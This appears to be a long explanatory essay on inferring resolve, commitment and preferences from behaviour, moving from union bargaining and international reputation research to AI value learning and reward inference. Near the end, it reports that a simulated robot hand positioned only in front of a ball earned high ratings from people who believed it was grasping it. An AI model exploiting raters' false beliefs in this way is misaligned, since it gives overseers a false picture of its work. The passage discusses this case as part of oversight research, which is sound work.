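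The evidence since then is mixed. FORRT's *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one replication attempt, which failed. That attempt was one of 26 replications of online experiments in Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues' *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (2024). Of these, 54 per cent succeeded, and the effects across all 26 averaged 45 per cent of the original size. However, Engeler and Raihani's *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers* (2024) again found that people who helped without checking the cost were more trustworthy, though its evidence on whether observers trusted them more was mixed.

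A strike is more like punishment than helping, since it hurts the company as well as the strikers. Engeler and Raihani found no similar advantage for people who punished without checking what it would cost them. *How Reputation Does (and Does Not) Drive People to Punish Without Looking* (Jordan and Kteily, 2023) reports four studies of whether people look at opposing arguments, rather than at personal costs, before punishing. The 10,343 American participants could read articles opposing a punitive political petition before deciding whether to sign it. An evaluator from the participant's own party saw either nothing, only whether the participant signed, or both whether they signed and whether they read the articles.

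Evaluators preferred people who signed. When signatures were visible, more people signed, including more who had not read the opposing articles. But evaluators preferred signers who had read those articles. When reading was visible too, more people read them, and the rate of signing without reading stayed about the same or fell. In this setting, a person who wanted to look good had reason to read the opposing case, whether or not it would affect their decision.

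The manager should therefore be careful about what she infers if the union refuses her offer without opening the accounts. The members may value equal pay too much for the figures to matter. Or they may be mistaken, and likely to stay mistaken because they won't read the document that would correct them. A strategic union may also leave the accounts unopened in public and study a copy in private. Opening them doesn't show a lack of conviction either, because a committed union still has to plan how long its strike fund will last.

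### Timing the refusal

People tend to decide faster when one option seems clearly better to them, so a quick refusal suggests that the offer was far from what the agent would accept. Arkady Konovalov and Ian Krajbich found this pattern in two-stage bargaining experiments, in which buyers took longer to reject an offer when rejection meant giving up more. A seller could have used these response times to estimate how much the buyer valued the goods. A buyer who realises this can gain by faking a quick answer, and buyers in the experiments manipulated their timing under some conditions but not others.

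How quickly the union refuses may show how strongly it prefers refusing, but not why. A committed union, a mistaken one that expects to win next week, and a strategic one whose officers agreed on their answer the night before may all refuse in a minute. Slowness is also ambiguous. Engeler and Raihani point out that someone who takes a long time to decide whether to punish may be worrying about the harm to the other person rather than what they would lose themselves.

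Comparisons of speed can also mislead. Myrseth and Wollbrant (2017), in *Cognitive foundations of cooperation revisited*, criticise research that inferred cooperation was intuitive because it was faster than other decisions, without considering how long it took in absolute terms. If one person answers in 10 seconds and another in 14, both may have had plenty of time to think. A delay may also be procedural, as when the union takes three days to reply because its committee meets on Thursdays.

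Response times are most useful when the manager can compare several decisions made by the same people under the same procedure. If the negotiators usually reject an offer within minutes but spend an hour on one that replaces the lower scale with a two-year delay, that offer is probably closer to the minimum they would accept. She could then explore similar offers without first deciding whether the union's objection is sincere.

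### When the agent knows it is a test

All of these tests become weaker when the agent recognises them. If a strategic union knows that the manager is making a private offer to test whether it is bluffing, it may refuse with probability 0.9 in private too. Her estimate of the probability that the union is committed then rises from 0.5 to only 0.51, as it would after a public refusal.

In *Natural and Strategic Generosity as Signals of Trustworthiness*, Gambetta and Przepiorka (2014) measured how people behave when they know that an act will count as evidence about them. At Oxford, 215 students each divided £8 with a stranger, giving either £1 or £3.50 and keeping the rest. They then played a trust game, in which one player decided whether to send money to a second, who could return a fair share or keep most of it. Some students knew before dividing the £8 that they would play the trust game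 and be able to reveal their earlier choice to the other player. The rest learned this only afterwards.

Overall, 80 per cent of the students who had chosen the generous split returned money in the trust game, against 28 per cent of those who had chosen the mean one. So generosity was good evidence of trustworthiness. Advance notice seems to have made it somewhat worse evidence:

| | No advance notice | Advance notice |
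|---|---|---|
| Chose the generous split | 20% | 32% |
| Chose the generous split, then pocketed the money | 3% | 11% |

By these figures, about one in seven of the generous students without notice went on to pocket the money, compared with about one in three of those with notice. But only ten students in the experiment were generous and then pocketed the money. The rise in the share who did both, from 3 to 11 per cent, was statistically significant, while the rise in generosity from 20 to 32 per cent was only marginally significant. A direct test of whether notice weakened the link between generosity and trustworthiness was inconclusive. Most of the students who might have gained by pretending did not do so, perhaps because only a few pounds were at stake.

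To try to avoid the problem, the manager might make similar offers at several depots and choose at random which ones to make in public, without telling the union why. Better still, she can look at what the union did before it had any reason to think she would study it, such as in an old depot dispute that nobody reported on.

This works less well when the union is suspicious. Suppose that a strategic union would lose 1 by refusing a good private offer, and 10 in later concessions if it were exposed as a bluffer. It will refuse if it thinks there is more than a one in ten chance that accepting would expose it. The manager can fail even if she keeps her purpose secret, because the union may be suspicious of every generous private offer.

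It would help if the union lost more by refusing. If it lost 5, it would pretend only if it thought exposure more likely than not. If it lost more than 10, a strategic union would accept even if it was certain it was being tested. An announced test can therefore still work, as a long enough warning strike can, provided the loss is not so large that a committed union would accept too.

Surprise does not help the manager tell a committed union from a mistaken one, since neither is performing for her. She would still have to correct the union's mistaken beliefs to tell the two apart. Surprise also does not guarantee a fair comparison. If she makes her private offers at small depots and her public ones at large depots, the answers may differ because of depot size. She needs to assign the offers at random or have some other good reason to think that the two groups are alike.

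An unannounced test is also hard to repeat. If the union learns that the manager used a confidential meeting to test it, the union will treat later meetings as tests and may stop believing her promises of secrecy. A strategic union will then refuse in private as often as in public, and a committed one may refuse to meet her at all.

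## How observers judge resolve in practice, and where they err

A government usually has to judge whether a rival will fight from what it already knows, such as how strong the rival is, what it has at stake, what it did last time and who leads it. It can seldom arrange a private offer or a surprise test. Political scientists have studied these judgements by asking people about hypothetical crises and by searching historical records for signs that governments treat a rival differently after seeing it back down. People in the experiments rely heavily on past behaviour, but researchers disagree much more about whether governments do.

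### What people treat as evidence

In a real crisis, clues to a state's resolve tend to occur together. A powerful state is more likely to have mobilised its army and to have won its last dispute, so an observer who expects it to stand firm could be relying on any of these facts. Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo (2019), in *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?*, separated the effects of such facts on observers' judgments with a *conjoint experiment*, in which researchers describe each case as a list of features chosen at random.

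Suppose people put a weak state's chance of standing firm at 30 per cent if it has not mobilised and 50 per cent if it has, and a strong state's at 50 per cent if it has not mobilised and 70 per cent if it has. Mobilising then adds 20 points, and so does strength. If the historical record contained only weak states that had not mobilised and strong states that had, a researcher would see a 40-point gap but could not tell how much of it came from mobilising and how much from strength.

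Kertzer and colleagues found that ordinary Americans give great weight to capabilities, stakes, signals and past actions when judging resolve. The public used all four, whereas rival theories of credibility tend to emphasize one or two. People also thought democracies were less resolved than autocracies. This is a problem for the theory that democracies make more believable threats because voters punish leaders who back down. Even if voters do punish them, a threat gains little credibility when the other side thinks democracies are less resolved.

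In a second version of the experiment, members of Israel's parliament, the Knesset, interpreted costly signals much as the American public did, and they too saw democracies as less resolved. This makes it harder to dismiss the public's answers as amateur guesses, though politicians and the public could share a prejudice. The experiment measures what people believe about democracies, and only a record of what democracies actually did could show whether those beliefs are right.

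These are also judgements about whether a state will stand firm, and not about whether it is committed, strategic or mistaken.

### Whether a reputation belongs to the leader or the country

If the bus drivers' union elects a new general secretary, the manager has to decide how much the union's record of refusals still counts. Renshon, Dafoe and Huth, in *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*, argue that a reputation should belong to whoever made the decisions. The record should therefore count for less if the departing secretary was powerful than if they merely carried out conference policy.

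In one experiment, 1,804 Americans read about a territorial dispute between country A and country B. The researchers randomly varied whether A had stood firm or backed down in its last two disputes with B, whether A's current leader had been in power then, how much control that leader had over foreign policy, and which country was stronger. Participants who read that A had backed down gave it on average a 35 per cent chance of standing firm this time, compared with 80 per cent among those who read that it had stood firm. The effect of past behaviour was about as large when A was the stronger country as when it was the weaker one.

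When country A had a new leader, its past conduct still changed the estimate by 35 points, so a large part of its reputation belonged to the country rather than the leader. Past conduct counted for more when the leader was the same, especially if that leader controlled policy. A second experiment used a much more detailed scenario, a confrontation between the United States and Iran that drew on a war game run by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank.

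| Extra effect of past conduct when the leader is the same | Leader has little influence | Leader has great influence |
|---|---|---|
| Country A and country B | 16 points | 24 points |
| United States and Iran | 5 points | 11 points |

In the Iranian case, a record of standing firm raised the estimate from 32 to 66 per cent, a gain of 34 points instead of 45. The smaller effect is consistent with participants also drawing on what they already knew about Iran. Renshon and colleagues are more confident in the existence and direction of the effects than in their size, because a short scenario can make past conduct far more prominent than it would be in a government's files.

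The 16 points are the oddest figure in the table because participants had read that this leader had "very little" control over foreign policy, yet they held him responsible for what his country had done. They may have doubted the description or supposed that even a weak leader has some say. They may also have given him credit for acts he did not choose, an error that psychologists have studied for decades.

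Danielle Lupton, a political scientist, studied how a new leader's reputation forms. Participants in her experiment followed one leader through a summit, negotiations and a crisis, and judged how resolved he was at each stage. Firm statements influenced them most at the start, when they had little else to go on. Such statements also created expectations, so a leader who talked tough and then gave way lost standing. Early impressions affected later judgments even when new evidence contradicted those impressions.

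Relying on first impressions need not be an error. An observer who uses Bayes' rule carries her earlier probability into each judgement, so if the union's new secretary has been firm twice and soft once, she should still count the two firm acts. She goes wrong if the order of the same three acts changes her final estimate without good reason. The weight people gave to words in Lupton's results is harder to defend. During the negotiations and the crisis, resolute statements affected their judgements about as much as resolute behaviour did, though any leader can make such statements.

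### Beliefs about what the other side believes

A reputation for resolve also works through *higher-order beliefs*, which are beliefs about another party's beliefs, because each side's resolve depends partly on how resolved it thinks the other is. If A thinks its firmness has impressed B, A has more reason to hold out next time, and B may expect this. Using a survey experiment on people close to the policy elite, Dafoe and colleagues estimated that higher-order beliefs accounted for 40 to 70 per cent of the effect of a reputation for resolve.

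So if a firm record raised people's estimate of A's resolve by 30 points, 12 to 21 of those points would come from this reasoning about beliefs. The other 9 to 18 would come from the direct inference that a country which stood firm before must care about such things.

The direct part reflects what observers think A is like. The rest depends on A believing that B is impressed, so only that part should disappear if A learns that B is not. To that extent A's resolve is strategic, even if it looks firm to observers.

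Dafoe and colleagues give the example of the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, who exaggerated his country's missile strength in the late 1950s. Americans worried in public about a "missile gap", so he concluded that they believed him and escalated the dispute over Berlin. The Americans knew he was exaggerating, and they let him find this out by leaking intelligence to NATO units that they knew Soviet agents had penetrated. He backed down. Khrushchev had acted strategically, but on a false belief about what Washington believed. An accurate account of the missiles alone would not have corrected that belief, because he already knew their true strength.

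Higher-order beliefs can also spoil a real commitment. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who throws her steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, which should persuade her opponent to swerve. But if he thinks she has a spare wheel under the seat, he will drive on. If she wrongly thinks he suspects a spare, she may keep her wheel even though throwing it out would have worked.

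### The dispute over past actions

Leaders care about their reputations. President Truman defended the intervention in Korea by arguing that failing to respond would invite aggression elsewhere. But a 1970s study of crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing found much evidence that statesmen expect to be judged by their past conduct, and very little that they judge others that way.

In 1996 Jonathan Mercer offered the psychological explanation that people attribute behaviour they dislike to character and behaviour they welcome to circumstances. The manager wants the union to yield, so if it does she will say that its strike fund had run low, and if it refuses she will say that it is stubborn. An adversary can therefore get a reputation for resolve but rarely one for weakness. The pattern is reversed for allies, because people want an ally to stand firm and so attribute its firmness to circumstances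 and its retreats to character.

Daryl Press argued in 2005 that leaders decide whether to believe a threat by asking whether the other side now has the power to carry it out without losing too much, and enough at stake to want to. He examined German assessments of Britain and France in the 1930s and American assessments of the Soviet Union during the Cold War. He did not find leaders in either case using an opponent's record of backing down to predict what it would do. On this view, a country that fights over something trivial to protect its credibility wastes lives, because fighting does not make its later threats more believable.

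In *Revisiting Reputation*, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo reply that Press looked at the wrong moment, because by the time a crisis begins, officials have already used the opponent's past behaviour to judge what it cares about. They spend their meetings on new information, such as troop movements. If a minister says that Britain has little interest in some distant islands, his colleagues may not ask why he thinks so.

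Their example is Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982. The Argentine foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, had concluded from Suez in 1956 and, more recently, Rhodesia that Britain would negotiate over colonial questions rather than fight. The Argentines discussed this before they invaded, so a historian who read only the records from the invasion to the arrival of the British fleet would find them saying that Britain did not value the islands enough to fight, but not why they believed it.

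Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo therefore counted which states were challenged in the first place. Their data covered 2,332 militarised disputes between states from 1816 to 2001, ranging from threats to wars. In their measure, a state acquired a bad reputation when it yielded without using force and a good one when it fought and won. They left out ambiguous outcomes, such as the 1973 war, in which Egypt lost on the battlefield but showed that it would attack a stronger enemy. The effect of each act faded to nothing over ten years.

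| Comparison | Chance of a new challenge |
|---|---|
| Yielded last year, against not having yielded for ten years | More than 2.5 times as high |
| The same, allowing for how many disputes the state had been in | More than twice as high |
| The same, counting only challengers that it had not yielded to | About 60 per cent higher |
| Yielded over territory last year, for new challenges over territory | More than 15 times as high |
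| No victory for ten years, against a victory last year | 50 per cent higher |

Any two states rarely come into conflict in a given year, so even a doubled risk is usually small. The effect of reputation was also limited, contrary to the old fear that a retreat anywhere will bring challenges everywhere. States that had only watched the retreat reacted less than the state that benefited from it. Yielding over other matters had a much smaller effect on territorial challenges, and the data could not clearly distinguish that effect from zero.

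### Which findings really conflict

Mercer disagrees with Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo about retreats. If adversaries attribute a welcome retreat to circumstances, as Mercer argues, it should not make them more likely to try again, but Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's historical data suggest that it does. Renshon and colleagues' experiments also suggest this, although their participants, except perhaps in the Iranian case, had no reason to want either outcome and so were not in the position Mercer described. Mercer does not disagree with Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo about victories, since he also expects unwelcome firmness to create a reputation.

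The conflict with Press is smaller than it looks, because officials can ignore an opponent's record during a crisis and still hold a view of its interests that the record helped form. Press accepts that it would be evidence that reputation matters if leaders used an opponent's history to assess its interests. He and his critics disagree about how often leaders do this, which neither the minutes of crisis meetings nor a count of challenges shows directly.

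The two camps have moved closer on policy too. A critic writing in War on the Rocks rejects the claim that the United States must intervene in one country to be able to coerce another, but agrees that the US record probably influences potential adversaries. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, writing in the same outlet, point out that governments that make concessions to separatists face more challenges from other separatists, and that countries that honour their alliances get better terms from later partners.

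The experiments and the historical data seem to contradict each other on whether a change of leader matters. Renshon and colleagues found that people give less weight to a state's past behaviour when a new leader takes over, while Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found no statistically detectable difference between states where the leader who had yielded was still in office and states where that leader had left. But failing to detect a difference is only weak evidence that none exists. The historical sample also mixes dictators with leaders who had to answer to a cabinet, and Renshon and colleagues expect a change of leader to have only a small effect in the second group.

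A state's retreat could predict later challenges without causing them. A state whose economy is collapsing may yield this year because it cannot afford a war, and attract challengers next year because everyone can see the collapse. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo control for military capabilities, and in one test they compare each pair of states only with itself at other times, which removes the effect of any lasting weakness. A temporary weakness that their measures miss could still explain some of the higher rate of challenges.

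### The disputes that never happened

A record of standing firm prevents some crises from starting. The most natural test of whether such a record matters is to compare how states with and without one fared in crises, but this leaves out the crises that were prevented, so it can show no effect even when the effect is large.

Suppose 100 states have soft records and 100 have firm ones, and each state faces one potential challenger. Half the challengers are determined and will act against any state. The rest are opportunists, who act only against a state with a soft record.

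| | Soft record | Firm record |
|---|---|---|
| Determined challengers who act | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| States that yield to them | 40 | 25 |
| Opportunists who act | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| States that yield to them | 10 | None (5 would have) |
| Yielded, out of all disputes that occurred | 50 of 100 | 25 of 50 |

A firm record halves the number of challenges a state faces. States with firm records are also less likely to yield to either kind of challenger, opportunistic or determined. But opportunists, whom almost any state would resist, never challenge them, so their remaining disputes are the hard ones. States therefore yield in half of their disputes whichever record they have, and a researcher who looked only at disputes would wrongly conclude that reputation is worthless.

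Renshon and colleagues cite Kenneth Schultz's argument that selection of this kind generally makes the harm from backing down look smaller than it is. The manager can make the same mistake with her files. If only desperate companies make lower-scale offers to unions known for toughness, those unions will look ordinary in a list of disputes over lower scales, so she also needs to know about the companies that never made the offer.

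Counting challenges, as Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo did, avoids this problem but not every distortion, and some distortions can exaggerate the effect of reputation rather than hide it. Paul Huth and his co-authors had earlier found that states which conciliated an opponent fared worse the next time they met. James Fearon objected that these studies treated states with no earlier dealings as if they had bargained well, which made the effect of reputation look too large.

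### Estimating resolve from the whole game

A researcher can deal with selection more directly by modelling the decision not to make a challenge. In 2003 Jeffrey Lewis and Kenneth Schultz showed how to do this for a simple crisis in which one state decides whether to challenge another. The target concedes or resists, and if it resists, the challenger fights or backs down. Each state knows its own payoffs but only the probabilities of the other's possible payoffs. The researcher estimates the payoffs that make the observed pattern of years without a challenge, concessions, retreats and wars most likely.

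To see how a quiet year becomes evidence, give the challenger 1 if the target concedes and 0 if nobody challenges. Let *q* be the chance that the target concedes, and *v* the value to the challenger of its better option if the target resists, whether that is fighting or backing down. It challenges if

q × 1 + (1 − q) × v > 0, that is, if v > −q / (1 − q)

If the target concedes half the time, any state with *v* above −1 will challenge, but if it concedes only one time in five, *v* has to be above −0.25. A challenge is therefore better evidence that a state can face a fight or a retreat when the target is stubborn than when it is weak. Not challenging is better evidence that the state cannot face either when the target is weak.

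Now suppose 40 per cent of potential challengers act when *q* is 0.5. The researcher learns that 40 per cent of them have *v* above −1. To estimate the average, she has to assume how *v* is distributed. If it follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the average is −1.25, and if the standard deviation is 2, the average is −1.51. Both distributions fit the 40 per cent. But if targets hardened until *q* was 0.2, the first would imply that 16 per cent of potential challengers would act and the second that 26 per cent would.

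Researchers need an exclusion restriction to decide between the two versions. They must find something that makes the target more or less likely to concede without changing what the challenger thinks of war or humiliation. They must also decide which years without a challenge to count. Paraguay does not challenge Norway, but this isn't evidence about Paraguay's resolve, because the two countries have nothing to fight over.

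Casey Crisman-Cox and Michael Gibilisco estimated a model of this family in which the same states face each other repeatedly, and used it to measure how much leaders lose by backing down. A government in the model may hold firm now to benefit later, so the estimates depend on the discount factor the researchers assume.

Models like these usually assume rational expectations, so researchers who use them can also mistake a false belief for resolve. For example, a challenger with *v* at −0.5 may face a stubborn target, with *q* at 0.2, but believe that *q* is 0.5. It challenges, because −0.5 is above −1. A researcher who assumes its belief is accurate will infer that *v* is above −0.25.

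### Taking a constraint for a conviction

If a conference rule forbids a union's officers to sign a lower pay scale, they will have to defend the rule in public whatever they think of it. People who hear them may well conclude that they believe in it. Psychologists call this *correspondence bias*, the tendency to infer that someone's attitude matches their behaviour even when the situation left them little choice.

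In the classic experiment, published by Edward Jones and Victor Harris in 1967, students read an essay for or against Fidel Castro and estimated what its writer really thought of him, on a scale from 10 (strongly against) to 70 (strongly for). Some believed the writer had chosen the side, and others believed an instructor had assigned it.

| | Essay for Castro | Essay against Castro | Difference |
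|---|---|---|---|
| Writer chose the side | 59.6 | 17.4 | 42.2 |
| Instructor assigned the side | 44.1 | 22.9 | 21.2 |

Readers did take the assignment into account, since it halved the difference. But if writers argue either case equally well, the two assigned essays should have scored about the same. The 21-point difference between them therefore needs explaining. The low score for the assigned essay against Castro is not in itself a mistake, because readers could reasonably expect most American students at the time to oppose him.

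Inferring a writer's attitude from an assigned essay may be partly sensible. If 60 per cent of Castro's supporters but only 40 per cent of his opponents could write such a persuasive pro-Castro essay when assigned to, reading it should raise the probability that the writer is a supporter from 0.5 to 0.6. The manager can also learn something from an officer who defends the rule with unusual warmth. In 1974, Melvin Snyder and Jones reported that people still inferred attitudes from assigned essays after writing one themselves, though the effect weakened when it was clear that the writers had been given their arguments. In 2018, Many Labs 2, a project that repeated well-known experiments around the world, again found the basic tendency to infer attitudes from assigned essays.

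A union that has bound itself and a union that values equal pay are both committed, so the bias would not mislead the manager about whether either union will sign. But it might lead her to offer the officers a statement of principle when they need help repealing the rule. The opposite error is just as possible. In Slantchev's example, a ruler could not believe that a president was unable to overrule his own Congress.

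Correspondence bias predicts that the manager will draw conclusions about the union's character from its retreats as readily as from its refusals, whereas Mercer's theory predicts that she will do so only from the refusals, which she did not want. The evidence that states suffer for yielding fits correspondence bias better, but it would also fit observers who had correctly learned something about the state that yielded.

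### Threats that look like mistakes

In August 2012 Barack Obama said that moving or using chemical weapons in Syria would cross a "red line". When the Syrian government used them a year later, he chose a diplomatic settlement over force. The threat may have been a reasonable gamble that failed. Or Obama, in his first term and speaking without a script after hurried meetings, may not have worked out what he would want to do if Syria defied him.

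Kenealy, Ollerenshaw and Lee, in *Observable Bounds of Rationality and Credibility in International Relations*, argue that observers assessing any threat ask how well the leader can predict how damaging it will seem to fight and how damaging to retreat. If she is inexperienced, exhausted or badly informed, her prediction is less reliable and so is her threat, even if she is sincere.

Suppose observers expect that, when a leader has to choose, retreat will be 1 unit worse for her than fighting. If they are fairly sure of this, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on a bell curve, they should give her a 98 per cent chance of standing firm. If she seems careless and the standard deviation is 1.5, the chance falls to 75 per cent, even though their best guess is still 1 unit.

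The same arithmetic gives the opposite result for a leader whom everyone expects to back down. If fighting would leave her worse off by 1 than retreating, greater uncertainty raises the chance that she will stand firm from 2 to 25 per cent. So seeming careless should make a threat less credible if people were inclined to believe it, and more credible if they were not. An experiment that averaged over both kinds of leader might show little effect of carelessness because two large effects would offset each other.

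To test their idea, Kenealy and colleagues designed a conjoint experiment in which 1,200 participants each judge ten leaders. Every leader promises on television to do whatever it takes to defend a territory, and two weeks later the enemy invades it. The profiles vary the leader's age, experience and university grades, the quality of the available intelligence, and whether the leader is jet-lagged, ill or worried about an injured relative. The researchers say a pilot study gave suggestive support for their expectations.

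Some of these features could matter in ways unrelated to careful reasoning. People may expect a former soldier to stand firm because they think soldiers are tough, and an 82-year-old to give way because they think the old dislike war. Tiredness and family worries are better tests because they reveal little about what a leader values, but their effects are likely to be weaker.

An observer who decides that a threat was a blunder can still be wrong to ignore it. If a union secretary loses his temper on television and swears never to accept a lower pay scale, the promise may bind him as much as one he had planned.

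## How the problem compares with learning human values

When the manager attributes a union secretary's outburst to bad temper, she infers both what he wanted and how he went wrong. Many AI researchers want machines to make the same two inferences about people in general, so that the machines can act on what people want even when nobody can write it down exactly.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

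The usual method for learning human values is *inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer gives a machine a reward function and the machine searches for behaviour that scores well. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour, usually a person's, and searches for a reward function that would explain it. The machine should not adopt that reward function as its own. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out that if a robot learns from watching someone in the morning that she wants coffee, it should make her some rather than want coffee itself.

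The method needs an assumption about how wants lead to acts. Most researchers assume *noisy rationality*, which means that people choose better acts more often but not always. In the standard version, the probability of an act rises exponentially with its value:

P(refuse) = e^(value of refusing) / (e^(value of refusing) + e^(value of accepting))

A union that refuses nine offers in ten must then value refusing about 2.2 more than accepting. The method allows for occasional slips but not for a mistake that the union keeps making. If the union refused because it misread the same clause every time, the method would still assign a higher value to refusing, and a longer record would make that result look more certain.

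### Any reward fits some planner

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could infer without assuming any particular kind of error. They treat behaviour as the result of two hidden things, a reward function R and a *planner* p, the procedure, rational or not, by which an agent turns its reward function into behaviour. Biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs all belong to the planner. Together they produce a *policy* π, a complete list of what the agent does in every situation:

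p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann give their observer the agent's whole policy π, so she can already predict everything the agent will do. They prove that she still can't infer the planner p and reward function R behind it, because any reward function fits any policy when paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always produces that policy.

Imagine a union that refuses every offer, in public and in private, before and after seeing the accounts, in the first encounter and the last. At least three readings fit:

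| How the union chooses | Reward for refusing | Reward for yielding | What it does | What would be good for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It picks the act with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Refuses | Letting it refuse |
| It picks the act with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Refuses | Getting it to yield |
| It follows the rule "refuse" whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | Refuses | Nothing makes any difference |

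Nothing in the union's behaviour rules out the anti-rational type, which hates refusing but always refuses, though it sounds absurd. The rule-follower is close to the commitment type of game theory. All three types act alike in every possible situation, so the manager could not tell them apart by making private offers or showing audited accounts. This makes the problem worse than the one described earlier, in which rational agents with different rewards behaved alike in one environment but might behave differently in another.

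A machine built to help such an agent could do a lot of harm. Suppose it has to choose one of two acts for someone, and each may be worth anything from −1 to 1 to her. If it always chooses the same act, that act may be worth −1 and the other 1, which is a loss of 2, the largest possible. Tossing a coin reduces the average loss in the worst case to 1, and no other method does better. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general proof by Tom Everitt and colleagues that whatever a machine does in this position, its loss under some reward function will be at least half the largest possible loss.

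### Why simplicity does not help

When many theories fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure how simple a planner and reward function are by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both.

Suppose the shortest program for someone's policy is 1,000 bits long. Adding an instruction to apply the planner to the reward turns any program describing her planner and reward into a program for her policy. If that instruction takes 20 bits, no pair can be shorter than 980 bits. The rule-following reading combines the 1,000-bit policy program with 20 bits to say "do this whatever the reward" and sets every reward to zero. It is 1,020 bits long, within 40 of the shortest possible. The other two readings are also short. The rational one gives a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else, and the anti-rational one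 reverses the signs. Each of these pairs puts all the information into one half and leaves the other trivial, and Armstrong and Mindermann call them *degenerate*.

An account that most people would find reasonable has to separate a person's wants from her errors. In an experiment Armstrong and Mindermann mention, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable account would have to specify how much of each price came from this error, and why the error seemed to be larger for chocolate than for wine. If these details brought the account to 1,500 bits, it would start at an enormous disadvantage, because the usual simplicity rule halves a theory's starting probability for every extra bit.

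Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the reasonable account is longer than the degenerate ones. If a person's behaviour comes from wants and reasoning, the shortest program for it might already contain both. But the degenerate pairs would then be about as short as the reasonable one, so simplicity would produce a tie instead of the wrong answer. Simplicity also can't be used to distinguish a person's reward function from its exact opposite. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward takes only a few more bits, and the resulting pair describes someone who wants the reverse of everything she seems to want and consistently fails to get it.

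The result also depends on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which the reasonable account is a single symbol. But an observer would already have to know which account is reasonable to choose that language. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not remove the problem.

### Agreeing about other people's mistakes

To choose between the pairs, an observer needs assumptions about what people probably want, or about what counts as reasonably rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, and she cannot derive them from observation alone. The manager makes them constantly. If the union yields after reading the accounts, she assumes that it wanted the money all along and had been wrong about the company. But the union would have behaved the same way if it had enjoyed refusing and stopped enjoying it once it saw the accounts.

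People seem to tell mistakes from preferences without difficulty. When a chess player loses her queen to a simple trap, everyone watching agrees that she blundered, not that she wanted to lose it. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their theorem applies to human observers too. If people with the same evidence agree, they must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simple explanations and that they did not learn from observation.

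The agreement is also incomplete. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Shared assumptions are still a natural starting point for a machine meant to serve the people who share them. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions and enough data will make it possible to infer the rest.

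### Adding what behaviour leaves out

One way recent research tries to supply the missing information is by modelling the person's beliefs. AI companies train many systems on people's ratings, and a rating can rest on a false belief about what the system did. In an early experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand meant to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, and people who thought it was holding the ball rated it highly. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose applying the rating to what the person believed had happened. If someone gave 10 points and believed the hand had grasped the ball, the machine should learn that grasping is worth 10.

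Lang and Forré assume that the machine knows exactly how a person forms her beliefs and lacks only the value she puts on each feature of the behaviour. They prove that her ratings reveal her values except for some ambiguity, and they describe when none remains. For example, if she believes in every video that the hand both grasped and lifted the ball, a rating of 10 could be split between the two features in any way. If she gives 4 to another video, in which she believes the hand grasped the ball without lifting it, grasping must be worth 4 and lifting 6. Nobody can describe a person's beliefs so exactly, so Lang and Forré also show that a broader model can replace the true one if it can represent every set of values and ratings that the true one allows and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building such models from large AI systems, but this is still only a proposal.

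A machine can also learn the link between behaviour and reward from examples. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a system on behaviour for which they already know the reward, without assuming that the behaviour is rational. To explain why they avoid assuming a planner, they cite a proof that a wrong model of behaviour almost always leads to a wrong reward, and another that in some settings a tiny error in the model can make the error in the reward almost unlimited.

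Schwarzer and colleagues assume instead that the rewards in their examples are correct and that new behaviour will come from the same source as the old. They prove that, under standard conditions, their method's accuracy approaches the best the behaviour allows as the number of examples grows. The method scored close to the maximum on an existing test with suboptimal behaviour. It also did well on robotics tasks, even with very poor demonstrations. These results are consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because the examples include rewards, which behaviour alone could not supply.

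If no more evidence is available, the machine can act cautiously. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes considering every reward function that fits the evidence and choosing the answer with the smallest worst-case error. In the paper's illustration, a simulated person values a ball, a square and a triangle at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The machine has to compare two ways of driving down a road scattered with these objects and estimate how strongly she prefers one to the other. The true figure is 0.39. After six pieces of evidence, anything from −0.62 to 1.02 still fits, so the machine answers 0.20, the midpoint, and can be wrong by at most 0.82. If it had picked arbitrarily among the fitting reward functions, it could have been wrong by 1.64.

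For comparisons of this kind, Lazzati and Metelli prove that their algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best possible guarantee with a manageable amount of data and computing. But a guarantee can be too weak to be useful. Here the range includes both positive and negative figures, so it doesn't show which way of driving the person prefers. Lazzati and Metelli also have to assume that the evidence constrains the reward, for instance that a demonstration is no more than a stated amount worse than the best, because demonstrations would rule out no rewards if every planner were allowed.

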